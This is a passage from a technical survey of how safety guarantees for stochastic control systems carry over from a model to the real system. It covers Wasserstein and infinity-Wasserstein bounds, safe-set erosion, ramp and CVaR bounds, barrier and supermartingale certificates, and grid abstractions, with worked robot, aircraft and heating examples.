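Every real failure is therefore paired with a simulated outcome with $H(w')\le L\beta$, so the probability of a real failure is at most the probability of a simulated outcome that meets this bound. This holds for every $Q$ in the ball, including the worst one. The proof enlarges the set of failing noise sequences by $\beta$, and $L$ converts that distance into a safety margin. $H$ needs to be Lipschitz only near the failing sequences.

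For the stopping robot, we treat the noise as an error in the rest point, so $L=1$, and set $\beta=1$ cm. If the model stops 50 cm before the wall, the collision probability is 0, whereas the average-distance Wasserstein bound was 2%. If the model stops 0.5 cm before the wall, the margin is less than $L\beta$, so the bound is 1 and guarantees nothing.

The improvement comes from a much stronger assumption. The earlier robot, which matches its model except for a 50 cm overshoot in 2% of runs, is 1 cm from the model in Wasserstein distance but 50 cm away in infinity-Wasserstein distance. Small errors in probabilities can also make the infinity-Wasserstein distance large. If the model puts 50% of its probability on each of two outcomes 1 m apart, and the true split is 49% to 51%, then 1% of the probability must move 1 m. The infinity-Wasserstein distance is therefore 1 m, although the average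 move is 1 cm. If the noise is unbounded and the model is a finite list of samples, the distance is infinite, however long the list. The paper's experiments avoid this problem by clipping or truncating most of the noise.

### The sampling test and its results

The probability on the right side of the lemma depends only on the simulator, so the filter can estimate it. For each of $M$ candidate switching times, the filter simulates $N$ runs and counts those with $H\le L\beta$. It then computes an upper confidence limit on the probability of such a run, corrected for testing $M$ candidates at once. With 50 candidates, 1,000 runs each and 90% confidence overall, a candidate with no such runs gets an upper limit of about 0.6%.

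The filter accepts a candidate if this limit is at most $(p-\alpha)/(1-\alpha)$, where $p$ is the allowed probability of failure and $\alpha$ is the probability that the backup policy later fails to stay in its region. With $p=10\%$ and $\alpha=5\%$, the threshold is 5.3%. The filter picks the latest accepted candidate, or keeps the previous switching time if it accepts none.

In the test with a Dubins vehicle, the researchers made the nominal noise by moving every true sample a distance $\beta$ in a random direction, so the lemma's assumption about $\beta$ held by design. They compared single decisions with long simulations, and at least 94% of the certified decisions met the safety requirement, against a target of 90%. In full runs from 25 random starts, the vehicle avoided two obstacles and remained safe 96% of the time. The best of four other methods scored 28%, although for two of them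 the score also counts cases where the solver found no solution. Raising $\beta$ from 0.01 to 0.5 increased the time to reach the goal from 7.5 to 10.1 seconds and the use of the backup policy from 21% to 33%.

The other two tests used more realistic noise, taken from prediction errors on a simulated Formula 1 car and a simulated F-16 in a canyon. Each test had 50 trials.

| System | $L\beta$ | Safe without the filter | Safe with it | Average speed without and with it |
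|---|---|---|---|---|
| Racing car on a 6 m wide track | $2\times0.25=0.5$ | 76% | 92% | 52.5 and 51.6 m/s |
| F-16 in a canyon | $50\times1=50$ | 40% | 88% | 200 and 194 m/s |

The filter made both vehicles much safer for a small loss of speed, but these results don't confirm the guarantee. The allowed failure probability for the F-16 was 5%, but 12% of its flights failed. The guarantee covers one decision at a time, so the risk can accumulate over a flight. The researchers also designed both vehicles' backup policies by hand, without verifying them. They used a single value of $L$ for all states, and the car's value came from 100 recorded laps and could be too low. No test of either vehicle combined the realistic noise with $\beta=0$, so the tests don't show how much of the improvement came from the margin $L\beta$ and how much from simulating many runs and having a backup policy.

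### What the margin costs

Erosion removes $\varepsilon$ from each side of a corridor. A corridor 1 m wide keeps 0.4 m of usable width when $\varepsilon=0.3$ m, and none when $\varepsilon=0.5$ m. If this corridor is the only connection between two large rooms, a robot can't get from one to the other when no usable width is left, even though most of the rooms' area may remain in the safe set.

The loss grows quickly with the number of dimensions. A cube with sides of length 1 in $n$ dimensions keeps $(1-2\varepsilon)^n$ of its volume.

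| Dimensions | 1 | 3 | 6 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volume left after 0.05 per side | 90% | 73% | 53% | 28% |
| Volume left after 0.10 per side | 80% | 51% | 26% | 7% |

These figures apply only when the safe set has limits in every dimension. The F-16 model has 12 state variables, but the canyon walls restrict only the aircraft's position, so a margin around the walls shrinks the safe set in at most three dimensions. If speed, attitude and rotation rates also had limits, margins on those limits would shrink the set in the other dimensions too.

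A single $\varepsilon$ must cover the largest error of the whole run, even if errors are small at the start. Using a separate margin for each step can keep more of the safe set, and the triangle-inequality argument allows this because it compares the two trajectories one step at a time. The earlier error bound, which starts at zero, grows by 10% per step and adds 1 mm each time, reaches 1.16 m after 50 steps. A fixed margin of that size leaves no safe position in the 1 m corridor, even at the start. With a growing margin, a model robot that stays on the centre line passes the check for the first 41 steps, because the error bound is still below 0.49 m.

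### When the tightened check fails

The real system is safe if the model passes the tightened check, but it may also be safe if the model fails. If the modeled robot drives 10 cm from the corridor wall, it fails a check with $\varepsilon=30$ cm, but the real robot hits the wall only if the error reaches 10 cm toward the wall. The error may never be that large, since $\varepsilon$ is only an upper bound, and the sixth-order example shows how loose such bounds can be.

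Region-by-region tightening can also reject safe behaviour. In the earlier example of a signal that must stay in $(-1,2)$ or in $(-2,1)$, eroding each interval by $\varepsilon=1.6$ leaves both empty, so no signal can pass. But a signal that stays at 0 meets the original requirement under any error below 1.6, because the two intervals together cover $(-2,2)$.

To show that the real system is unsafe, one erodes the unsafe set by $\varepsilon$ instead of enlarging it. If the model enters this smaller set $U_\varepsilon$, every trajectory less than $\varepsilon$ from the model's enters $U$. With $\varepsilon=1$ cm, the real robot is safe if the model robot's rest point is more than 1 cm before the wall, and it collides if that point is more than 1 cm beyond the wall. For the model robot that stops 0.5 cm before the wall, neither check determines whether the real robot collides.

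For random systems, the pair of checks gives a range. *Automated Verification and Synthesis of Stochastic Hybrid Systems* (2021) describes the use of modified requirements to bound the real probability from above and below. If the trajectories are less than $\varepsilon$ apart with probability at least $1-\delta$, then

$$P(\text{model avoids }U^{\varepsilon})-\delta\ \le\ P(\text{real system avoids }U)\ \le\ P(\text{model avoids }U_{\varepsilon})+\delta.$$

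Suppose the model avoids the enlarged unsafe set in 90% of runs and the eroded one in 97%, and $\delta=2\%$. The real system is then safe in 88% to 99% of runs, which is too wide a range to show whether it meets a 95% requirement. Of the 11 points between these bounds, 4 come from $2\delta$ and 7 from model runs that enter the enlarged set but not the eroded one. A more accurate model therefore narrows the range most when many runs pass close to the boundary.

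## Smoothed indicators and barrier functions

Eroding the safe set works best when an engineer knows how far any real outcome can be from the model's. Often the only known error is an average, the Wasserstein distance $W$ between the real and modeled distributions, and the duality inequality turns $W$ into a bound only for Lipschitz functions. A smoothed indicator is Lipschitz because it replaces the jump at the edge of the unsafe set with a slope.

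### The ramp bound

For a width $\varepsilon>0$, let

$$\phi_\varepsilon(x)=\max\Big(0,\ 1-\frac{d(x,U)}{\varepsilon}\Big).$$

This ramp equals 1 on the unsafe set $U$ and falls linearly to 0 at distance $\varepsilon$. Its Lipschitz constant is $1/\varepsilon$, because distance to a set is 1-Lipschitz and cutting off negative values can't make a function steeper. It also lies between the indicators of the unsafe set and of the enlarged set:

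$$\mathbf 1_U\ \le\ \phi_\varepsilon\ \le\ \mathbf 1_{U^{\varepsilon}}.$$

Let $X$ be the model's outcome and $Y$ the real one. Then

$$P(Y\in U)\ \le\ \mathbb{E}[\phi_\varepsilon(Y)]\ \le\ \mathbb{E}[\phi_\varepsilon(X)]+\frac{W}{\varepsilon}\ \le\ P(X\in U^{\varepsilon})+\frac{W}{\varepsilon}.$$

The first and last steps use the two indicators, and the middle step is the duality inequality. The final expression is the bound that conformance gives when $W/\varepsilon$ is the probability that the two outcomes are far apart. The previous expression is better, because the ramp only partly counts outcomes near the outer edge of the band, and an engineer can compute $\mathbb{E}[\phi_\varepsilon(X)]$ from the model alone.

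### An average error of 1 cm

Suppose the stopping robot's model is random. Half of its runs stop at points spread evenly over the last metre before the wall, so the probability density there is 0.5 per metre. The other half stop earlier, and no run reaches the wall. Let $W=0.01$ m.

The enlarged set contains a band of width $\varepsilon$ before the wall, so the bound on the real collision probability is $0.5\,\varepsilon+0.01/\varepsilon$, with $\varepsilon$ in metres. This is 0.225 at $\varepsilon=5$ cm, where the second term dominates, and 0.27 at 50 cm, where the first does. The bound is smallest at $\varepsilon=\sqrt{0.01/0.5}\approx0.14$ m, where each term is about 0.07 and the total is about 0.14. If every outcome moved by at most 1 cm, as *Distributionally Robust Safety Under Arbitrary Uncertainties* assumes for its noise, the added probability would be $0.5\times0.01=0.005$.

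Using the ramp's expectation gives a somewhat better bound. The ramp's average height over the band is one half, so the bound becomes $0.25\,\varepsilon+0.01/\varepsilon$, which has a minimum of 0.10 at $\varepsilon=0.20$ m.

For a density $p$ near the boundary, the two bounds are $2\sqrt{pW}$ and $\sqrt{2pW}$. Both scale with the square root of the model error, so halving either bound requires a model four times as accurate. Reducing the average error a hundredfold, from 1 cm to 0.1 mm, lowers the ramp bound only tenfold, from 0.10 to 0.01.

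### The exact worst case

The square root is not a weakness of the ramp. Blanchet and Murthy (2016), in *Quantifying Distributional Model Risk via Optimal Transport*, compute the highest probability that any distribution $Q$ within Wasserstein distance $W$ of the model's distribution $P$ can give to a closed set $U$:

$$\sup_{W(P,Q)\le W}Q(U)\ =\ \inf_{\lambda\ge0}\Big\{\lambda W+\mathbb{E}\big[\max(0,\,1-\lambda\,d(X,U))\big]\Big\}.$$

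With $\lambda=1/\varepsilon$, the right side equals the ramp bound at its best width, so that bound is exact, and no argument that uses only the model and $W$ can improve on it.

The worst distribution comes from moving the outcomes closest to the unsafe set onto its edge until the allowed average movement is used up. For the robot, this means moving every run that stops within 20 cm of the wall. These runs have probability 0.10 and move 10 cm on average, so the average over all runs is 1 cm. Moving twice as many runs would mean including those that stop up to twice as far from the wall, which requires four times as much movement. The probability that can be moved therefore grows as the square root of the allowed average movement.

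Blanchet and Murthy also show that the worst-case probability equals the model's probability of an enlarged unsafe set, provided that the enlarged set's boundary has zero probability under the model. An average error of 1 cm therefore has the same effect here as a 20 cm safety margin. *Path-Space Model Risk via Signature-Induced Optimal Transport* (2026) extends the duality to several transport costs with separate budgets and applies it to whole paths.

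Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn solve the version in which the model is a list of $N$ samples. If the safe set is an open polytope, the worst-case probability of being unsafe is the value of a finite convex program, which is linear if distances are measured in the 1-norm or the maximum norm. When the state can lie anywhere in space, the program reduces to averaging the ramp over the samples and optimizing its width.

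For example, suppose 20 simulated stops each have weight 0.05, and the closest three are 4, 6 and 14 cm from the wall. With a budget of $W=1$ cm, moving the first stop onto the wall uses 0.2 cm and moving the second uses 0.3 cm. Moving the third would take 0.7 cm, but the remaining 0.5 cm is enough to move only five sevenths of its weight. The worst-case collision probability is therefore $0.05\times(2+5/7)\approx0.136$.

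If the samples come from the real system, the radius $W$ has to be large enough for the ball of distributions to contain the true one with high confidence. In $m>2$ dimensions, this radius shrinks only like $N^{-1/m}$, and the added probability shrinks even more slowly because it scales with $\sqrt W$. With six dimensions, halving the added probability takes about 4,000 times as much data. Counting failures in $N$ real runs has an error of about $1/\sqrt N$ in any dimension, so it is the better method for a single fixed unsafe set. The Wasserstein ball is more useful when the unsafe set isn't fixed in advance because, as Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn point out, their bound stays valid even if the engineer chooses the set after looking at the samples.

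An early use in reinforcement learning shows how large the required margin can be. In *Safe Wasserstein Constrained Deep Q-Learning*, Kandel and Moura (2020) train a controller to charge a lithium-ion battery quickly within safety limits. They put a Wasserstein ball around the prediction errors of the network that estimates constraint violations, and tighten each limit by an offset that covers the worst distribution in the ball. For $\ell$ errors with range $R$ and confidence $\beta$, the radius is $R\sqrt{(2/\ell)\log(1/(1-\beta))}$, which is 0.077 for 1,000 errors, a range of 1 and 95% confidence. Moving 5% of the probability across the whole range changes the distribution by a Wasserstein distance of at most 0.05, which is within that radius. So if the limit may fail 5% of the time, the offset has to equal the largest possible error. Kandel and Moura call their guarantees idealistic for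 a different reason, which is that the prediction errors measure how much the network's estimate changes in training, and only roughly how wrong it is. They still found that the offsets improved safety in the battery task.

### Smoother curves

The ramp has a kink at each end, so an engineer who wants gradients may prefer a smoother curve. Smoothing doesn't remove the trade-off between width and slope. Any non-negative function that is at least 1 on $U$ and has Lipschitz constant $L$ must be at least $1-L\,d(x,U)$ everywhere, so it is nowhere below the ramp of width $1/L$. The ramp therefore has the lowest expectation on every model among functions with Lipschitz constant $L$ that never fall below the indicator.

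The proof requires $\phi_\varepsilon$ to stay above the indicator because its first step is $P(Y\in U)\le\mathbb{E}[\phi_\varepsilon(Y)]$. Two popular smoothings fall below the indicator in places. The sigmoid $1/(1+e^{k\,h(x)})$, with $h$ the signed distance, is only $1/2$ at the wall. A robot that always ends up 1 cm inside the wall has a collision probability of 1, but with $k=20$ per metre its expected sigmoid is 0.55. A Gaussian blur, which averages the indicator over random shifts of the state with standard deviation $s$, is also $1/2$ at a flat wall.

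The repair is to divide by the smallest value on the unsafe set. If a non-negative function $\psi$ is at least $a$ on $U$, Markov's inequality gives

$$P(Y\in U)\ \le\ \frac{\mathbb{E}[\psi(Y)]}{a}.$$

The sigmoid of a signed distance is at least $1/2$ everywhere on $U$, so twice the sigmoid is always an upper bound on the indicator of $U$. Doubling the blur also gives an upper bound for a flat wall, but not for a thin obstacle. At the centre of a post 2 cm wide, a blur with $s=10$ cm is only 0.08, and it is lower at the edges, so with an expected blur of 0.05 the robot could still hit the post more than half the time.

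The table gives each curve's best result for the robot, with the doubled curves capped at 1.

| Curve | Stays above the indicator | Best setting | Added probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indicator of the enlarged set, plus $W/\varepsilon$ | yes | $\varepsilon=14$ cm | 0.141 |
| Ramp | yes | $\varepsilon=20$ cm | 0.100 |
| Cubic S-curve, $3t^2-2t^3$ with $t=1-d/\varepsilon$ | yes | $\varepsilon=24$ cm | 0.122 |
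| Sigmoid | after doubling | $k=11.8$ per metre | 0.118 |
| Gaussian blur | after doubling, at a flat wall | $s=14$ cm | 0.113 |

The differences are small, so a smooth curve is a reasonable choice for training. It matters more that anyone reporting an average sigmoid doubles it before calling it a bound on the failure probability.

### Conditional value-at-risk

Conditional value-at-risk, the average cost over the worst $1-\beta$ fraction of outcomes, also stays above the indicator. Take the cost $Z=-h(Y)$, which is negative when the real outcome is safe. A standard formula is

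$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\beta(Z)=\min_t\Big\{t+\frac{\mathbb{E}[\max(0,Z-t)]}{1-\beta}\Big\}.$$

If this is negative, the best $t$ is negative too. Call it $-\varepsilon$. Rearranging gives

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\max\Big(0,\ 1-\frac{h(Y)}{\varepsilon}\Big)\Big]<1-\beta.$$

The function inside the expectation is the ramp, except that it keeps rising inside the unsafe set. It is at least 1 there, so the failure probability is below $1-\beta$. A negative conditional value-at-risk therefore gives a ramp bound whose width comes from the minimization.

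Replacing the model with the real system raises the minimum by at most $W/(1-\beta)$, because for every $t$ the expression being minimized averages a function with Lipschitz constant $1/(1-\beta)$. To guarantee less than 5% failures with $W=1$ cm, the worst 5% of model runs must stop more than 20 cm before the wall on average. In the example with density 0.5, this condition certifies every failure limit above 10%, which matches the exact worst case. *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2024), a survey, gives a duality result for worst-case risks of this kind over general transport distances.

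The ramp and conditional value-at-risk give different results when some of the model's own runs end in severe collisions. Suppose 99% of model runs stop 50 cm before the wall and 1% overrun it by 3 m. With $W=1$ cm, a ramp of width 50 cm limits the real collision rate to $0.01+0.02=3\%$. But the worst 5% of model runs end 20 cm past the wall on average, so conditional value-at-risk can't certify even a 5% limit. It depends on how far the runs go past the wall, which is useful if deeper collisions do more damage but needlessly strict if the question is only how often collisions happen.

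### A soft minimum over unsafe particles

In *Risk-Aware Belief Control Barrier Functions over Random Finite Sets*, the controller does not know how many obstacles there are. It represents them with equally weighted samples, or particles, and must keep enough of these on the safe side. The total weight of the particles in the failure set, the object positions that would make the robot unsafe, estimates the expected number $\Lambda$ of objects there. The filter assumes that the number of objects in the set has a Poisson distribution, so the probability that the set is empty is $e^{-\Lambda}$. A 5% risk limit therefore requires $\Lambda\le\log(1/0.95)\approx0.051$. If 3,000 particles represent four objects, at most 38 particles may be in the failure set.

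To avoid the jumps in this count, the controller drops the 38 lowest safety margins and takes a soft minimum of the remaining margins $s_i$:

$$h_b=-\frac1\kappa\log\sum_i e^{-\kappa s_i}.$$

A soft minimum never exceeds the true minimum, so $h_b\ge0$ implies that the original count is within its limit. In the obstacle tests, with 8,000 particles and $\kappa=100$ per metre, the soft minimum can be up to 9 cm below the true one.

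New sensor readings still cause jumps because they make the filter add, remove and move particles. The researchers allow for this by enforcing a stricter risk limit between readings. With a limit of 1% instead of 5%, a reading can add about 31 unsafe particles before the robot breaks the 5% limit. The proof uses an exact minimum and covers one such update, but the controller doesn't ensure that the risk falls back below 1% before the next one.

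In 100 simulations in which a robot had to keep four objects in view, the controller failed in none at the 1% level and in 5 at a 20% level. Controllers that reduced each object's particles to a single point failed in 49 and 31. These results support using the whole set of particles. However, the guarantee applies only to the filter's belief, and the researchers leave the gap between that belief and the real objects to future work.

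### Barrier functions over many steps

The ramp bound also applies to a run of many steps if $W$ measures the distance between whole trajectories. Engineers more often know the error of a single step, and a barrier function lets them use it directly. This is a non-negative function $B$ that is at least 1 on the unsafe set and whose expected value rises by at most $c$ per step from any safe state:

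$$\mathbb{E}\big[B(x_{k+1})\mid x_k=x\big]\ \le\ B(x)+c.$$

The probability of failure within $N$ steps is then at most $B(x_0)+cN$. The proof uses the stopping argument for simulation functions, except that the expected value may rise by up to $c$ at each step.

Now suppose that, from every safe state, the real system's next-state distribution is within Wasserstein distance $w$ of the model's. If $B$ has Lipschitz constant $L$, its expected value after one real step exceeds the model's prediction by at most $Lw$. The barrier therefore still works on the real system with $c+Lw$ in place of $c$, and

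$$P(\text{failure within }N\text{ steps})\ \le\ B(x_0)+N\,(c+Lw).$$

A robot follows the centre line between two walls, each 1 m away from the line. In the model, each step shrinks its sideways offset $x$ by 10% and adds Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1 cm. The robot starts on the line and takes 100 steps, and the one-step error $w$ is 0.1 mm.

| Barrier (capped at 1) | Model's bound, $cN$ | $L$ | Charge for model error, $NLw$ | Total |
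|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\lvert x\rvert$ | 0.80 | 1 | 0.010 | 0.81 |
| $x^2$ | 0.010 | 2 | 0.020 | 0.030 |
| $x^4$ | 0.00002 | 4 | 0.040 | 0.040 |
| Ramp from 0 at 30 cm off the line to 1 at the wall | 0.0005 | 1.43 | 0.014 | 0.015 |

The barrier $x^4$ gives by far the best bound on the model but only the third best on the real system, because it is too steep near the walls. An engineer who plans to transfer a certificate should minimize $c+Lw$ from the start.

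The total of 1.5% is close to the best possible, because a real robot with an average error of 0.1 mm per step could match the model on almost every step but jump 1 m sideways once in 10,000 steps. It would then have about a 1% chance of a collision over the run. If the error were at most 0.1 mm on every step, the real and modelled positions would never differ by more than 1 mm, and an eroded corridor would lose almost nothing.

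The barrier argument allows the error to change from step to step. *Distributionally Robust Control Synthesis for Stochastic Systems with Safety and Reach-Avoid Specifications* (2025) places a Wasserstein ball around the disturbance distribution and treats the environment as an adversary that can choose any distribution in the ball at each step. If the next state changes by at most $K$ times the change in the disturbance, a ball of radius $\theta$ gives $w=K\theta$.

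Finding $w$ for a learned simulator is harder. As and colleagues bound $w$ by a constant times the spread of next states across randomized simulators, plus a term for the mismatch that randomization can't remove and terms that shrink with more samples. The spread is easy to compute but the mismatch isn't, so a small spread would be misleading if all the simulators shared the same mistake.

### Finding a barrier that transfers

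*StochasticBarrier.jl* (Mazouz, Mathiesen and colleagues, 2026) is a toolbox that searches for barriers on systems with Gaussian noise. One method looks for a polynomial and proves the required inequalities by writing certain expressions as sums of squares. Another divides the safe set into cells and gives $B$ a constant value on each, which turns the search into a linear program. In more than 30 case studies with one to six dimensions, the toolbox was faster than existing tools and gave higher safety bounds, in some cases a bound of 1 where another tool found 0.

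A polynomial barrier grows without limit, but capping it at 1 preserves all three conditions and leaves a finite $L$, the steepest slope inside the bounded safe set. A piecewise-constant barrier jumps at every cell edge, so $L$ is infinite and the Wasserstein term is useless, as it is for the indicator. The toolbox's method for piecewise-constant barriers uses upper and lower limits on the probability of moving between cells. An engineer could widen those limits to cover the real system, but would need to know the error in the probabilities themselves.

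Xue (2026) proves in *Sufficient and Necessary Continuous Barrier-like Conditions for Discrete-Time Stochastic Reach-Avoid Verification* that requiring a continuous barrier often doesn't rule out safe systems. Earlier theorems guaranteed only a barrier that may jump, and continuous functions can't approximate a jump closely everywhere. Xue's theorem assumes that the next state always has a small probability of landing in any given small region of the state space, which is true, for instance, if the noise has a bounded density. If the reach-avoid probability also exceeds the required level from every initial state, then a continuous barrier exists, and so does a polynomial one. A polynomial is Lipschitz on a bounded region, but the theorem doesn't limit its slope, so $L$ may be too large for the transfer to be useful.

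The barrier condition can also include the model error. *Characterization of Safety in Stochastic Difference Inclusions using Barrier Functions* studies systems in which an input is drawn at random and an adversary then picks the next state from a set. The expected value of $B$ must rise by at most $c$, even under the adversary's worst choice. If the set contains every state within $\beta$ of the model's prediction, the certificate covers all errors up to $\beta$, and $B$ doesn't have to be Lipschitz.

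Checking the adversary's worst choice for every random input takes a lot of computation. The paper shows that one can replace the random input by its mean if the sets are convex, $B$ is concave, and some technical conditions hold. Concavity limits this shortcut in the paper's water tank example, where rainfall is random, demand is adversarial, and the tank can fail by running dry or overflowing. A concave function that is at least 1 for both an empty and a full tank is at least 1 at every level in between, so it gives no useful bound on the probability of failure. Each failure needs its own barrier, and the union bound then adds the two probabilities.

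*PAC Finite-Time Safety Guarantees for Stochastic Systems with Unknown Disturbance Distributions* (2026) fits the barrier to samples of the disturbance when its distribution is unknown. The fitted barrier could look better on those samples than on new data. The paper accounts for this using Rademacher complexity, which measures how well a class of functions can fit random noise, and obtains a guarantee that holds with a chosen confidence. This approach needs samples from the real system, but not a Wasserstein distance or an $L$.

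### Logarithmic certificates

The error term $NLw$ grows with the number of steps because an ordinary barrier may rise at each step. For a reach-avoid task, a certificate can be required to decrease until the system reaches its target, and this decrease can offset model error. A reach-avoid supermartingale is a non-negative function $V$ that is at most 1 on the initial states and at least $1/\alpha$ on the unsafe set, where $\alpha$ is the allowed failure probability. Outside the target, its expected value must fall by some $s>0$ at each step while $V$ is below $1/\alpha$. If $Lw<s$, the expected value still falls on the real system, so the guarantee holds there with the same $\alpha$ and no time limit.

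However, $V$ has to climb from 1 to $1/\alpha$ between the initial states and the unsafe set. If they are a distance $D$ apart, then

$$L\ \ge\ \frac{1/\alpha-1}{D}.$$

For $\alpha=10^{-4}$ and $D=1$ m, $L$ is at least 9,999 per metre. Badings, Koops and colleagues (2024), in *Policy Verification in Stochastic Dynamical Systems Using Logarithmic Neural Certificates*, therefore train a neural network to represent the logarithm of such a function. The network has to climb only from 0 to $\log(1/\alpha)$, so the lower limit on its Lipschitz constant falls to $\log(1/\alpha)/D$, or 9.2 per metre. The condition on each step becomes

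$$\log\mathbb{E}\big[e^{V(x_{k+1})}\mid x_k=x\big]\ \le\ V(x)-s.$$

Badings and colleagues introduced the logarithmic form to reduce the computation needed for verification on a known model. A computer can check the condition only at grid points and has to use $L$ to cover the states between them. If $V$ changes by at most $r$ between a grid point and a nearby state, the left side also changes by at most $r$. In one of the paper's examples, with $\alpha=10^{-4}$, the logarithm allows a grid more than 60 times coarser in each dimension. The method verified success probabilities as high as 99.9999%.

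The paper also computes tighter upper limits on a network's Lipschitz constant, which would reduce the model-error term in any of these bounds. The usual method multiplies the norms of the layers. Badings and colleagues also give different neurons different weights and use the fact that the activation function is partly linear, which lowers the limit for a small example network from 10 to 4.

The logarithm also helps with model error if the error moves every outcome by at most $\beta$, because the left side of the condition then rises by at most $L\beta$. With $L=9.2$ per metre and $\beta=0.1$ mm, a fall of slightly more than 0.0009 per step is enough to offset this rise.

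Using $V$ doesn't help when only the average error is bounded, because the guarantee depends on the expectation of $e^V$, whose Lipschitz constant can still be as large as $L/\alpha$. No other certificate could solve this problem either. An average error of 0.1 mm allows a 1 m jump into the unsafe set once in 10,000 steps, which uses up the whole allowance of $\alpha=10^{-4}$ in a single step. Guarantees of 99.99% or more therefore need a limit on the largest error or on the probabilities of rare events, and an average Wasserstein distance provides neither.

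### Certificates on a finite learned model

Akshay, Bansal and Mahla (2026), in *Certifying Almost-Sure Reachability in Unknown MDPs*, study the transfer of a falling certificate from a model with estimated transition probabilities to a system with finitely many states. The certificate shows that the system reaches a target with probability 1. It is a ranking supermartingale, a non-negative function $V$ whose expected value falls by at least $s$ per step outside the target. One natural choice of $V$ is the expected number of steps to the target, which falls by exactly 1 per step on average.

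The states have no distances between them, so the largest value of $V$, $M$, replaces the Lipschitz constant. Let $\eta$ be the sum of all absolute errors in the transition probabilities. The expected value of $V$ after one step differs between the model and the real system by at most $M\eta$, so the certificate remains valid if $M\eta<s$.

Akshay and colleagues tested this condition on seven small systems, using the expected number of steps as $V$. The certificate remained valid on all seven, but the condition held for only four. The worst case had 100 states and one rare transition, which raised $M$ to 10,667. With $\eta=0.01$, the guaranteed fall was $1-M\eta\approx-106$, while the smallest actual fall was 0.96. The condition is pessimistic because it multiplies the total error by the largest value anywhere, even if the errors and the large values occur in different places.

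A small change to the proof would certify one of the three failed cases, a cyclic system with $M=82.5$ and $\eta=0.02$. Since $V$ lies between 0 and $M$, and each state's errors add up to zero, the expected value of $V$ can change by at most $M\eta/2$, so the guaranteed fall becomes $1-0.825=0.175$.

The paper also proves that no number of samples fixed in advance is enough to produce such a certificate by sampling alone. Suppose the only way out of some state has a probability of one in a million. It takes about 3 million samples to see that exit with 95% confidence, and until then the state looks impossible to leave. A transition this rare would hardly affect a bound on failures within 100 steps, but it determines whether the system reaches its target with probability 1.

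Knowing a lower limit $p_{\min}$ on all non-zero transition probabilities removes the obstacle. If every state has a path of at most $k$ steps to the target, then $\eta<(p_{\min}/2)^k/k$ is sufficient. For $p_{\min}=0.1$ and $k=5$, this condition requires a total error below $6\times10^{-8}$, although the certificates in the seven tests remained valid with errors of 0.01 to 0.02.

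## When the safety probability itself can be compared across models

A certificate on a finite model can tolerate small errors in transition probabilities without a notion of distance between states. When errors are measured this way, an engineer can also keep the safety indicator without smoothing it or eroding the safe set, because if each step's probabilities are nearly right, the probability of staying safe over a whole run is nearly right too. This works when noise spreads every transition over a range of states, or when the model has finitely many states and never merges a safe state with an unsafe one.

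### How noise smooths the safety probability

Let $A$ be the safe set and $V_k(x)$ the probability of staying in it from step $k$ to step $N$, starting at $x$. Abate, Katoen and colleagues (2010), in *Approximate model checking of stochastic hybrid systems*, compute it backwards:

$$V_N(x)=\mathbf 1_A(x),\qquad V_k(x)=\mathbf 1_A(x)\int_A V_{k+1}(y)\,t(y\mid x)\,dy,$$

where $t(y\mid x)$ is the probability density of the next state.

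The safety probability can jump at the edge of the safe range, as the safety indicator does. Suppose a heated room must stay between 17 and 22 °C. At each step a controller removes 10% of the deviation from 19.5 °C, and disturbances add Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.25 °C. From exactly 22 °C, the next temperature has a mean of 21.75 °C, one standard deviation below the limit, so with one step left the room stays in range with probability 0.84. From 22.001 °C this probability is 0, because the room has already left the range.

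Inside the range there is no jump. Two nearby temperatures $x$ and $x'$ lead to two overlapping bell curves for the next temperature, and

$$|V_k(x)-V_k(x')|\ \le\ \int_A V_{k+1}(y)\,\big|t(y\mid x)-t(y\mid x')\big|\,dy\ \le\ \lambda h_2\,|x-x'|.$$

Here $\lambda$ is the size of the safe set (its length, area or volume) and $h_2$ is the Lipschitz constant of the density as a function of $x$. The argument uses only the bound $0 \le V_{k+1} \le 1$, so it doesn't matter where $V_{k+1}$ jumps.

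Abate and colleagues also allow the system to switch between $m$ modes, such as a heater being on or off. Their Lipschitz constant inside the safe set is

$$K=m h_1+\lambda\big(h_2+(m-1)h_3\big),$$

where $h_1$ is the Lipschitz constant of the switching probabilities and $h_3$ that of the density of the next state after a switch. The proof treats every possible next mode as if it had probability 1. Since the probabilities of the modes add up to 1, one can replace $h_2+(m-1)h_3$ by the larger of $h_2$ and $h_3$.

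### From a continuous system to a grid

Abate and colleagues use $K$ to justify a simplified model. They cut the safe set into cells of diameter at most $\delta$, choose one point in each cell, and compute the probability of moving from that point to every other cell. One extra state, which the system can't leave once it enters, represents everything outside the safe set. The result is a finite Markov chain, which standard software can check.

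The chain's probability of staying safe is within $NK\delta$ of the true probability. Moving a state to its cell's chosen point changes the safety probability by at most $K\delta$, and the chain makes this move once in each of the $N$ steps. No cell crosses the boundary of the safe set, so the indicator's jump there adds no error.

Guaranteeing a safety probability on the real system requires a higher probability on the chain. If the grid error is at most 2 percentage points, a 92% result on the chain guarantees at least 90% on the real system, and the test accepts every starting state whose true probability is at least 94%. The margin is in probability, not distance, but Abate and colleagues point out that it can still exclude a large region if the probability is nearly flat there. For example, if the true probability is 91% across most of the safe set, the chain may give 89% to 93% there,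 and the test could reject that whole region.

### The heating study

The case study has two rooms, each with a heater that switches at random with probabilities that depend on the temperature. The rooms' temperature ranges are 17–22 °C and 16–23 °C. A step lasts 15 seconds and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.25 °C. With ten intervals per room and four combinations of heater settings, the chain has 401 states, including the failure state. Building and checking it over 50 steps took about 1.5 seconds on a desktop computer of the time.

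A longer horizon adds almost no computation time, and 5,000 steps took 1.7 seconds. Adding states slows the computation much more, and it took 54 minutes with 50 intervals per room and almost 11 hours with five rooms of only five intervals each.

Abate and colleagues call their error bound conservative but don't evaluate it for this grid. For the moderately steep heater settings, their formulas give $K\approx839$ per degree. The cells have a diameter of about 0.86 °C, so over 50 steps

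$$NK\delta\approx 50\times839\times0.86\approx36{,}000.$$

A probability can't be wrong by more than 1, so the bound gives no information here. Reducing the bound to 0.05 would take about 7 million intervals per room, or 200 trillion states.

Most of the excess comes from the product $\lambda h_2$, which is calculated as if the density changed at its steepest rate over the whole safe set. Total variation distance works better because it directly limits how much the expected safety probability can differ between two next-state distributions. For the two rooms, it lowers $K$ to about 1.7 and the error bound to about 74. Reducing the bound to 0.05 would then take about 900 million states, far fewer than before but still far more than the study's grids contain. The paper's plots of the safety probability are therefore useful as estimates, but the error bound is too large to guarantee their accuracy.

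### Errors that build up over steps

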